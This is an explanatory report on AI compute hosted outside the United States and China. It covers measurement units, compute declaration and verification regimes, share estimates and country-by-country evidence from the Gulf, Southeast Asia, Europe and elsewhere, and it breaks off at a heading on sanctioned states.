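# AI compute outside the United States and China, and how compute reporting should cover it

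## What is AI compute, and what does it mean to declare it?

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. It is one of three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms, the procedures that determine what the chips do with the data. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that are manufactured, bought and installed in buildings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on that difference. Outsiders can detect large stocks of chips, suppliers can withhold chips, officials can count them, and only a few companies can make them.

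An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and researchers adopted them for neural networks around 2010. The American company Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else. Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design their own.

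The chips work in groups. A common type of server holds eight GPUs, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips mostly go into cabinets of 72, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Network links join many servers into a cluster that can work on a single task, and a data centre houses one or more clusters along with their power supply and cooling. The boundary between one data centre and the next is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI, a research group that produces many of the public estimates in this field, counts nearby buildings as one site if they share a hardware owner or an operator, and uses 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb for "nearby".

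Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, need enormous numbers of chips for both training and deployment. In training, the model learns from a vast body of text, images and other data. A job that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that the computing power required for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. In deployment, many copies of the finished model answer users at once. Developers prefer to put the chips for a large job close together because distance slows the traffic between them, so the largest sites have grown. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

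### Counting in chips and counting in power

A raw count of chips says little, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert to H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

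H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Based on the unit counts in You et al., Huawei's Ascend 910C is equivalent to roughly three-quarters of an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 to two-thirds, and Nvidia's A100, which first shipped in 2020, to a little under a third.

The conversion is less precise than its decimal places imply. It uses peak speed, which real workloads seldom reach, and it ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, an advantage for large models, yet the conversion puts both chips in the same category. For some chips, even the peak speed is a guess. Huawei's 910C has no published 8-bit rating, so You and colleagues assumed it was twice the 16-bit rating.

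The second unit is electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The difficulty is that a power figure can cover the chips alone, the servers around them, all the IT equipment, or the whole facility with its cooling and losses. At Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the GPU servers accounted for at least 830 MW in mid-2026 and the IT equipment for 946 MW. Whole facilities typically draw about 1.3 times their IT power, which would put the site's total at about 1,230 MW.

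Loose boundaries like these can distort world totals. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), from the technology news site The Decoder, put the world's stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents, needing over 10 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, put AI data centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so if the lower figure covers chips alone, that difference in what is counted explains much of the gap. It does not explain the full threefold difference, so the two estimates probably also differ on how much hardware exists.

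Even with the boundary fixed, the two units can rank countries differently. Europe 2031 puts China at around 5% of world compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. If those shares are right, Chinese-owned hardware uses about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of computing as other hardware. Individual sites show the same pattern. The figures below come from three of Epoch AI's 2026 site profiles, *Colossus 2*, *Colossus 1* and *Huawei Horinger*; the last column is calculated by division.

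| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | about 1,180 |
| Colossus 1, United States | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 276,000 | 340 MW | about 810 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | about 480 |

Horinger is 18% of the size of Colossus 2 by power but 7% by computing capacity. The two American sites also differ in computing capacity per unit of power because Colossus 1 contains older chips, so the age of the hardware matters as well as its nationality. Europe 2031 defends its use of gigawatts partly by arguing that Europe and the United States run equally efficient hardware. That seems fair for chips of the same age, but a country that bought heavily in 2023 and little since would look larger in gigawatts than in computing capacity.

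Power is a useful measure because outsiders can estimate a site's power capacity from the chillers and cooling towers visible in satellite images. But the number and model of the chips are a better starting point for a formal declaration. Anyone who has both can look up the specifications and calculate H100-equivalents and rated chip power. Estimating H100-equivalents from power requires a guess about which chips the site contains. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 10 MW would support fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's efficiency and nearly 12,000 at that of Colossus 2.

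### One data centre, four countries

A data centre in country A might hold 20,000 AI chips that a cloud company from country B owns. An AI developer from country C rents all of them over the internet, and a manufacturer in country D made them. Country A is the host country, where the chips are located. The cloud company is the owner, which holds title to the chips wherever they are. The AI developer is the tenant. Country D is a producer country, a term that covers any state whose firms make the chips, their memory or the machines that manufacture them, so the same chips can have several producer countries.

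Arrangements of this kind are common. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 1, and in May 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, signed an agreement to use all of that site's capacity. Both firms are American, but the owner of a data centre is often from a different country than the one hosting it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The operator runs the facility or sells the cloud service, and is often, but not always, the owner. Investment is a rough stand-in for computing capacity, and the data stop in 2024, so the percentage is best treated as a first estimate.

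Several of these countries have a legal claim at once. Under the territorial principle, A may regulate what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, B may regulate its own company's conduct abroad, and C may regulate the developer's. Richardson and colleagues stress that a claim is not the same as control. A government's ability to obtain data or restrict a machine's use depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

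The same overlap can lead to chips being counted several times or not at all. Each of the four countries could hold a record of these 20,000 chips: A in building permits and grid connections, B in company accounts, C in rental contracts, and D in sales ledgers. Someone who added the four records together would report 80,000 chips. If each government assumed that another was responsible for reporting them, the total would be zero.

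Published statistics already reflect these distinctions. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) counts chips by owner, so it credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the developer renting them. A separate Epoch dataset, presented in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, covers use by five leading developers. A third, in its *Geopolitics of AI* collection, uses customs and production data to estimate which countries the chips are in. The Chinese shares above come from the first dataset, so they include chips that Chinese companies own but not those they rent abroad.

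### Declaring, checking and capping

A compute declaration is a formal statement of how many AI chips a state or company has, of what kind and where. A declaration for the invented data centre might list 20,000 chips of a named model on 1 January, at a named address in country A, with about 40 MW of IT power, owned by one named firm and leased to another. The date matters because chip vendors generally record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips run in a data centre, and the rules have to specify who declares them during that time.

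A declaration regime is a set of rules for who must declare their compute, above what amount, to whom, and how the declarations are checked. Most designs would exempt small holdings. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) excludes hardware that could not support a large training run, mainly to limit the cost of checking and the burden on people who pose little risk, such as the owner of a personal computer.

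Declaring compute is different from verifying or limiting it. If a country reports that it has 20,000 chips, it has declared them. If inspectors count the chips on site, they verify the report. If a treaty allows the country no more than 15,000, that is a limit, and the report shows that the country has exceeded it. A state could accept declaration but refuse verification and limits. Accepting verification and limits without declaration is harder, because a limit on chips that nobody has counted would mean very little.

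*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported, and divides verification into two tasks. The first is to confirm that what a party has declared is true and within the rules. The second is to confirm that nothing is missing, by accounting for all activity in known data centres and then making sure that no hidden data centres exist. For a chip count, the second task is harder, because an inspector can check a listed entry by visiting its address but has no address for chips missing from the list. Undeclared compute means chips that a party had a duty to declare but left out, whether deliberately or by mistake.

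A declaration has some use even without inspectors. It commits a government to a number that others can compare with satellite images, sales figures and trade records, and if an unlisted data centre later comes to light, the government has a false statement to explain. It also gives later checks a baseline. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under any future control regime through declarations that states make on joining, and detection would then have to find the rest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, however, and that must be right when a government is determined to cheat.

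Governments have more immediate reasons to want the figures. The Advisory Board argues that states have less cause to assume the worst and race each other when they can see one another's capacity. Sastry and colleagues emphasize visibility, since a country's stock of chips roughly indicates what AI it could build, and they explore an international chip registry among other measures. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, argues that Washington cannot properly enforce its existing restrictions without knowing what computing power Chinese firms hold and how they use it.

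But declaring a data centre's location and size can reveal military priorities or a company's plans, and the Advisory Board warns that even such basic facts may expose other strategic secrets. This risk is greater for public declarations than for confidential ones made to a trusted body, if rivals could agree on one.

Most of the world's AI chips belong to American and Chinese companies, so an exchange of declarations between those two governments would be the obvious place to begin. Whether other states, the third countries, must declare too depends partly on whether the duty falls on owners or hosts. Suppose that in the invented data centre, A is a third country and B is the United States. If owners must declare, the American declaration already includes the 20,000 chips, and A need do nothing except perhaps confirm the number. If hosts must declare, the chips go unreported unless A takes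 part. If the owner also comes from a third country, no American or Chinese declaration covers the chips under either rule, unless it includes chips that American and Chinese firms rent or sell abroad. How much this matters depends first on how many such chips there are.

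## How much of the world's AI compute lies outside the United States and China?

Probably about a sixth of the world's AI compute lies outside the United States and China. Published figures imply anything from a tenth to a little over a fifth, and none of them comes from an official count, because no public register records where the world's AI chips are. Researchers estimate the distribution from customs records, company announcements and planning documents. Most of them aim to compare the United States with China, or to estimate carbon emissions, so they usually calculate the share of third countries by subtracting the two leaders' shares from the total. Any error in those two shares therefore affects the third-country figure. If the true American share is 75% and a researcher puts it at 72%, the error is small for the United States, but it would turn a third-country share of 15% into 18%.

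Lists of chip owners are not enough to answer this question. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where chips are located, and American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad, so American companies could own a large share of the world's AI chips even if a much smaller share is in the United States.

### Counting shipments and counting sites

Customs records give the broadest coverage, because an import normally leaves a record even if the buyer never announces the purchase. For Epoch AI's AI chip imports explorer, released in October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz combined customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. By their estimate, 72% of the computing capacity is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is in other countries.

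Customs records show where a shipment crossed a border, but chips can move on afterwards. AI servers often pass through countries where companies assemble, store or resell them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares mirror trade data, the exporter's and importer's records of the same flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst using only Malaysia's figures would count $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia, although China recorded them as imports.

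This gap is small. At roughly the original Colossus's hardware cost of $35,000 per chip, $3.2 billion buys about 90,000 chips, or half a percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Smuggling as a whole could matter more. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China by all routes through 2025 is about 3% of the world total, so a customs count that left all of those chips in transit countries would overstate the third-country share by about three percentage points.

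The alternative is to add up the performance of individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and data on notable AI models to compile a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had to be on a single campus and, when it came online, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at that time. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, played marginal roles. IFP, a think tank in Washington, still used "roughly 75%" for the American share in a 2026 policy paper.

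But the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If third countries hold a tenth of that, the third-country machines that Pilz and colleagues observed amount to 1–2% of the world total. The rest of the 10% depends on their belief that the missing systems are distributed in roughly the same way. That is a reasonable guess, but a modest error in it would matter. If the dataset covers 15% of the world's capacity and third countries hold 20% of the part it misses, their true share would be 18.5%, almost exactly what the customs records suggest.

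It is hard to tell whether the gaps in the data raise or lower third countries' share. In March 2025 the entry threshold was equivalent to about 2,000 of the chips in Colossus, which excludes many of the smaller clusters that third countries are more likely to have. But Google hardly publicises where it deploys its own chips, so a dataset built from public announcements probably undercounts its capacity, which is mostly American. Government and university machines, which make up more of the stock in Europe and Japan, are easier to find. A later version of the same data gives a similar answer. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unsigned web page that draws on 482 of the clusters, puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%, which would leave 11.6% for third countries.

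### What China's low figure shows about public evidence

In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) needed to know where AI data centres are because using a megawatt-hour of electricity in Poland causes far more emissions than using one in Sweden. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres of all kinds from nearly 15,000 webpages of operators, governments, utilities and other sources. Few public records state whether a building runs AI, and the researchers found specific evidence of AI hardware, workloads or purpose-built facilities in only 181 cases. They trained a statistical model on the physical features of these sites, including power capacity, cooling and rack density, and used the resulting rules to identify others, counting borderline sites in part.

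This procedure identified 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, including 9.2 GW (67%) in the United States. Xie and colleagues use published expansion plans to project 48.5 GW by 2030, with 35.3 GW (73%) in the United States, 2.5 GW (5%) in China and 10.7 GW (22%) in third countries. The ten largest national markets, including the United States and China, would hold 93% of the 2030 total. The other eight, led by Britain, would hold about 15% of the total, or roughly two-thirds of the third-country share.

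Xie and colleagues' projection for China in 2030 is surely too low. Europe 2031's estimates imply that China already had about 3.5 GW at the start of 2026, well above that projection. ChinaTalk estimates Chinese compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Running that much compute would take about 2.4 GW of IT power if all the hardware were as modern as that in Colossus 2, which it certainly isn't, or nearly 6 GW at the efficiency of the Horinger data centre.

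The most likely explanation is that Chinese operators, utilities and local governments publish less of the information the method needs. Xie and colleagues label sites without enough evidence "unresolved" instead of free of AI, but these sites still add nothing to a national total. Because the model learns from sites with good public evidence, it probably works best in countries where operators publish more about their data centers. The published uncertainty range for electricity use in 2024, 54.8 to 59.1 terawatt-hours (TWh), is narrow because it accounts for doubts about things such as load factors and start dates, but not for facilities that nobody found. The Federal Reserve (2026) had the same problem with Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, and advises readers to treat the Chinese figures there as lower bounds.

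Missing sites could bias the estimated third-country share in either direction. Missing Chinese sites inflate every other country's share. If China had 15% of the 2030 total and all other countries had exactly the capacity that Xie and colleagues project, the third-country share would drop from 22% to about 20%. But some third countries may well publish as little as China does, and their missing sites would lower the estimated third-country share. An inventory built from public documents therefore overstates the capacity of open countries relative to secretive ones. This limits its use for checking compute declarations, because its coverage would be worst for the states that most need checking.

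The inventory includes mixed-use facilities, which introduces another bias. It weights borderline sites by the strength of the evidence of AI, not by the fraction of their electricity that goes to AI, so a large cloud campus with one hall of GPUs can contribute much more than its AI capacity. Such campuses are plausibly more typical of Europe or Singapore than of Texas, which would also push up the third-country share.

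### What the announced plans add up to

Published plans are an even less reliable guide to future compute than to present compute. Europe 2031 expects the world to have about 370 GW of AI compute by 2031, more than seven times what Xie and colleagues project for 2030. The extra year of growth explains a little of the gap, but the main reason is that Xie and colleagues add up documented projects, while Europe 2031 forecasts the supply of chips, which is limited by the machines that make them. If the larger total is roughly right, most of the data centres that will exist in 2031 have not yet appeared in any public document.

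Of its total for 2031, Europe 2031 assigns slightly more than 5% to Europe and about 11% to other countries outside the United States and China, or 16% together. China gets about 15% and the United States a little under 70%. The European figure has the firmer basis, because the project keeps a database of known and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 MW. These add up to about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some announced sites will never be built, that some plans are still secret, and that ordinary cloud data centres may hold AI chips it does not track, but argues that these errors partly cancel out.

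The 11% for other third countries is closer to a judgement than a count. Europe 2031 supports it with a list of gigawatt-scale announcements in six countries, from the United Arab Emirates to Brazil, that total almost 24 GW, or about 6% of 370 GW. To reach 11%, every project on the list would have to go ahead, and smaller or unannounced projects would have to add the other five percentage points, some 17 GW. That could easily happen over five years, but the estimate is uncertain.

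The forecast also mixes counts by location with counts by ownership. Its European figure covers data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, while its current Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. The US share is the remainder. The forecast could therefore count a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia twice, in both China's share and Malaysia's.

### Why the answers differ

Differences in definition explain less of the spread than one might expect. For example, the customs-based count covers everything delivered since 2022, including chips that have since failed or gone out of use, while Pilz and colleagues count only machines in operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips either, on the grounds that sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. For now, total deliveries since 2022 nearly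 equal the stock in use. The two figures will diverge once the many chips bought in 2024 and 2025 begin to wear out.

Measuring compute in gigawatts instead of H100-equivalents more than doubles China's share and shrinks every other country's share by about 7%, so a third-country share of 18% becomes about 17%. The third-country share changes little because these countries mostly buy the same hardware as American firms.

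The smuggling estimates suggest that re-exports could account for perhaps three percentage points. Missing sites are by far the biggest problem. The best site-level data come from Epoch AI's explorer, which covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. These are giant campuses, averaging well over 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and most campuses of that size are in the United States. The other 56% is spread over an unknown number of mostly smaller sites, and nobody knows how many of those are in third countries.

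The customs-based 18% deserves the most weight because it is the only one of the four figures that does not depend on somebody having publicised or discovered a particular building. Its most obvious bias comes from chips that pass through a third country on their way to China. These inflate the third-country share by up to three points, so 15–18% seems a fair range. The 10% from Pilz and colleagues looks too low because their data cover so little of the world, and the 22% from Xie and colleagues looks too high because their data omit so much of China.

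### From shares to chips

Converting a share into a number of chips requires a world total, and that total is growing so fast that any figure for it needs a date. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, up from about 16 million three months earlier and 12 million in mid-2025.

One estimate of growth since then comes from Li, who reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. According to a Russian news report on that work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the comparison covers all AI chips sold to date and runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

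The total can also be estimated from quarterly sales. Vendors sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, vendors would have sold another 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and a little over 6 million in the second, which again brings the total to about 31 million. This agreement only helps check the arithmetic, since both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data. If the trend held, the total reached about 39 million by the end of September 2026. Shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

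These totals are uncertain because most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data have an upper bound about twice the lower bound, and the data leave out the smaller chipmakers. Some of the chips sold may also not be running yet. About 25 million of the 31 million H100-equivalents would have been in operation by mid-2026 if installation takes one quarter, or about 20 million if it takes two.

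The table applies each share to the 31 million sold. For the two forecasts, the results only illustrate scale, because the shares are for 2030 and 2031. The third-country shares from Epoch AI, Pilz and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues are what remains after subtracting the US and Chinese shares from the total.

| Estimate | Basis | United States | China | Third countries | Share of 31 million H100-equivalents |
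|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of known systems, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 3.1 million |
| Europe 2031 | Power, forecast for 2031 | just under 70% | 15% | 16% | 5.0 million |
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Computing capacity delivered since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 5.6 million |
| Xie and colleagues | Power, documented sites and plans for 2030 | 73% | 5% | 22% | 6.8 million |

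Countries outside the United States and China probably host around 5 million H100-equivalents, and the four sources give a range of 3 to 7 million. The 18% share fits the world total best because both count deliveries since 2022. The figure would be 2 million if we counted only chips in operation and used the lowest share and the longer installation delay.

Even 3 million is nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 2 and a little more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. An exchange of declarations that covered only American and Chinese territory could therefore miss at least as much hardware as it counted in China. The comparison with China makes third countries look stronger than they are in one respect, because their compute is scattered among dozens of states with no common government, and much of it belongs to American firms.

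### Is the share rising or falling?

The share of AI compute outside the United States and China has fallen over the longer run. Computing capacity was more evenly spread before 2020, when governments and universities owned most of the large machines. Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to American companies, whose dominance in cloud computing and AI development drew the new hardware to the United States. Europe's share has continued to fall. Analysts put it at 6–7% in early 2025, and Europe 2031 now assumes about 5%.

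It is less clear how the share outside both countries will change. In Xie and colleagues' inventory, the American share of capacity rises from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030, but mainly at the expense of China's share. Sites outside the United States used 19.2 of the 57.2 TWh in 2024. The inventory's emissions figures for China imply that it used at most 6 TWh, so third countries used at least 23% of the total. In 2030 they would use about 57 of 250 TWh, which is also 23%. These figures suggest that the third-country share will stay flat or fall slightly, though the inventory understates China's part in both years.

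Although that line is flat, the mix of countries changes. Xie and colleagues expect AI electricity use to grow nearly fivefold in the United States and at least eightfold in Malaysia, India and Britain. They expect it to less than double in the Netherlands and Singapore, which both built early. The Federal Reserve likewise expects the United States to keep its lead while several economies in Asia and the Middle East expand notably.

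Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to just above 5% by 2031. The near-term numbers are hard to reconcile with that rise. If Europe has 2 GW at the end of 2026, and the world's 30 GW more than doubles over the year as the forecast assumes, Europe's share would first drop to about 3%. To reach 8% two years later, Europe would have to build several times faster than the rest of the world. The forecast also assumes that companies will complete most of the projects they have announced.

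Third countries' share of AI compute seems likely to stay stable until a few of the gigawatt-scale projects in the Gulf, India or France are running. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the amount of compute in these countries would still more than double over the next year, even if their share fell from 18% to 15%.

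## Which third countries host AI compute, and who owns and uses it?

Malaysia probably hosts more working AI compute than any other third country. Three data centres in its southern state of Johor appear to hold over a million H100-equivalents, around a fifth of all AI compute outside the United States and China. Their main tenants are probably Chinese companies. The ranking would be different if it were based on announced projects, because France, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India each have several gigawatts of them. However, the UAE's flagship project had no AI chips running as late as November 2026.

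The evidence on individual countries is patchy. Epoch AI's site data now cover 99 data centres with 15.7 GW of IT power, but most are in the United States. For many third countries, the only public evidence is a list of planned projects, one or two known machines, or a total for all data centres, not just those used for AI.

### The Gulf

The UAE's largest project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI announced it in May 2025 with the Emirati AI company G42 and four other firms, including Nvidia and Oracle. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a 10-square-mile campus that would have 5 GW of capacity when complete, of which OpenAI's data centre would use 1 GW.

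No part of the Stargate UAE site was running on 18 November 2026, when Epoch AI last revised its site profile, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Epoch expected two buildings with 200 MW and about 253,000 H100-equivalents to start up in December 2026, and the full gigawatt site, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, to be running in January 2028. G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

The 2028 figure is uncertain. Epoch's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows no clear sign of work on further buildings. Chip supply may limit growth more than construction does. Reported export agreements would let G42 or Oracle buy about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If those were B300s, a recent Nvidia model worth about 2.5 H100s, one year's allowance would fill only the first two buildings. Reaching Epoch's total would take about 700,000 more B300s in the other 800 MW, so the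 forecast depends on much faster chips, a looser export limit, or both.

The war with Iran began after Epoch's last image. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and infrastructure at a third site in Bahrain, according to Freedom Bunker's *Fueling Next Wave Of Innovation* (2026), which calls these the first drone strikes on civilian cloud infrastructure in a military conflict. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain services again later that month, according to ASPI's *Beijing's Manus move tests whether Singapore-washing survives in the AI era* (2026). Amazon started moving customers to other regions but did not confirm whether drones had hit its Bahrain building.

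In April, Epoch AI's Josh You judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail the worldwide buildout, but could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. It is unclear how much the war delayed Stargate UAE. Epoch extrapolated its December date from the pace of construction before the war, so the date does not account for any wartime delay. Because of the war, the directory Data Center Map now gives addresses and coordinates in some Middle Eastern countries only to paying subscribers. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves outsiders with less information for checking a Gulf declaration.

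Europe 2031 lists three announced projects in Saudi Arabia, of 1.5, 1 and 1 GW. It acknowledges that multi-gigawatt projects outside the United States and Europe may be more likely to fail.

### Southeast Asia

Singapore was South-east Asia's early leader in data centres. It has more than 70 data centres of all kinds, totalling about 1.6 GW, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. That is an average of about 23 MW each. But the buildings strained the island's land, water and energy, and in 2019 the government paused approvals for new ones. Malaysia welcomed the industry instead and soon drew investment from Chinese technology companies, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). Singapore's publicly funded compute is small. The government committed S$270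 million to expanding its National Supercomputing Centre and related training, which would buy perhaps 6,000 chips if all the money went on hardware.

Johor is just across the water from Singapore and has cheap electricity and good submarine cables. It has 16 of Malaysia's 27 new data centres, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Three landlords ran 74% of Malaysia's built IT capacity in December 2024, according to BeBeez: Bridge Data Centres (32%), DayOne (29%) and AirTrunk (13%). DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Johor is Malaysia's largest known AI site, with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents. That is several times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest.

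Investment figures are much less reliable than figures for sites. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) says that investors have put about $559 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia since February 2025. The Nusajaya campus has an estimated cost of $17.9 billion, so $559 billion would pay for 31 campuses like it, with a total of 18 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly half of all AI compute bought worldwide by September 2026. The investment figure must be wrong or include a great deal of spending on things other than AI chips.

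The American company OpenAI has also signed up for dedicated capacity at two sites that the Australian company Firmus plans in Malaysia, according to *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026).

Indonesia's known AI compute is on Batam, an island close to Singapore. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* estimates one site there at 84,000 H100-equivalents and 72 MW. Oracle owns the chips, and Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle would lease the buildings from DayOne. In April 2026 DayOne signed an electricity contract for a second Batam campus of 450 MW, according to The Jakarta Post's *BP Batam, PLN sign deal to power city’s second hyperscale data center* (2026).

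In Thailand, developers have moved from small facilities to large campuses around the Eastern Economic Corridor, an industrial zone near Bangkok. The government has approved a pilot scheme that lets data centres buy up to 2 GW of renewable power directly from generators, TechNode Global reports. This cap on electricity purchases does not show how many AI chips the country has. Chinese cloud firms are expanding in Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

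The region's plans became much less certain in November 2026. A new US rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to all four countries, but exempts buyers based in the United States. The Jakarta Post's *Rewriting ASEAN’s AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Dell, Super Micro and other manufacturers to halt AI server shipments there while they dealt with the tighter controls.

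### East Asia and India

Japan's best-documented machine is ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer that opened to users in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200s, about 1% of Nusajaya's estimated capacity. Japan also has private clusters and cloud data centres, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) does not give national totals because companies rarely publish a full inventory. It also warns that knowing a cloud provider has data centres in a country does not show how many AI chips are available there. Japan could therefore have many times ABCI's capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts several new sites of a few hundred megawatts in Japan.

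Europe 2031 also lists announced projects of 3 GW and 1 GW in South Korea, and one of 3 GW and two of 1 GW in India. India's total of 5 GW equals the planned capacity of the entire Abu Dhabi campus.

Taiwan matters far more as a producer of chips than as a host. Europe 2031's list of gigawatt-scale announcements includes none in Taiwan. Customs data are harder to interpret for Taiwan than for most countries because its factories handle huge numbers of AI chips and servers that end up elsewhere.

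### Europe

Europe should have about 2 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's site data, lists 20,096 Nvidia B200 chips at Øvrebø in southern Norway, equivalent to about 51,000 H100s. In a typical arrangement, the American cloud company CoreWeave owns the chips and appears to lease the whole 42 MW building from Bulk, a Norwegian firm. Epoch names OpenAI as a possible user but labels that speculative.

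The centre of Europe's AI compute should shift south if companies build what they have announced. Europe 2031 expects nearly 21 GW in 2031, with 37% (about 7.8 GW) in France and 9% (1.9 GW) each in Norway and Germany. It calls these three countries the largest "compute owners", although it counts compute by location, not ownership. Portugal has a gigawatt-scale project, and the Netherlands, Romania, Italy and Britain have plans for sites above 500 MW.

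Britain's rank is uncertain. Xie and colleagues put it first among third countries in 2030, while Europe 2031 places it outside Europe's top three a year later. Xie and colleagues included mixed-use cloud campuses, which may favour Britain. Europe 2031 gives more weight to recent announcements, which favours France.

### Canada, Brazil, Australia and Israel

Canada has announced projects of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW, and Brazil has announced projects of 1.5 GW and 1 GW. The new US licensing rule covers Brazil as well as the four Southeast Asian countries.

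Firmus's Melbourne data centre in Australia is smaller than the Norwegian site and, unlike it, has a local owner. It is probably already running. Epoch estimates that it went into operation in August 2026 with 18,400 B300 chips, equivalent to about 46,000 H100s. The building has more cooling than those need, so it may hold more chips.

Nvidia plans to deploy over 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030 with several cloud providers, including Crusoe and Nebius. If all were current models, they would equal half a million H100s. Freedom Bunker suggests that Israel could take hardware meant for Southeast Asia, although Nvidia has not confirmed any diversion.

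### Russia and other sanctioned states

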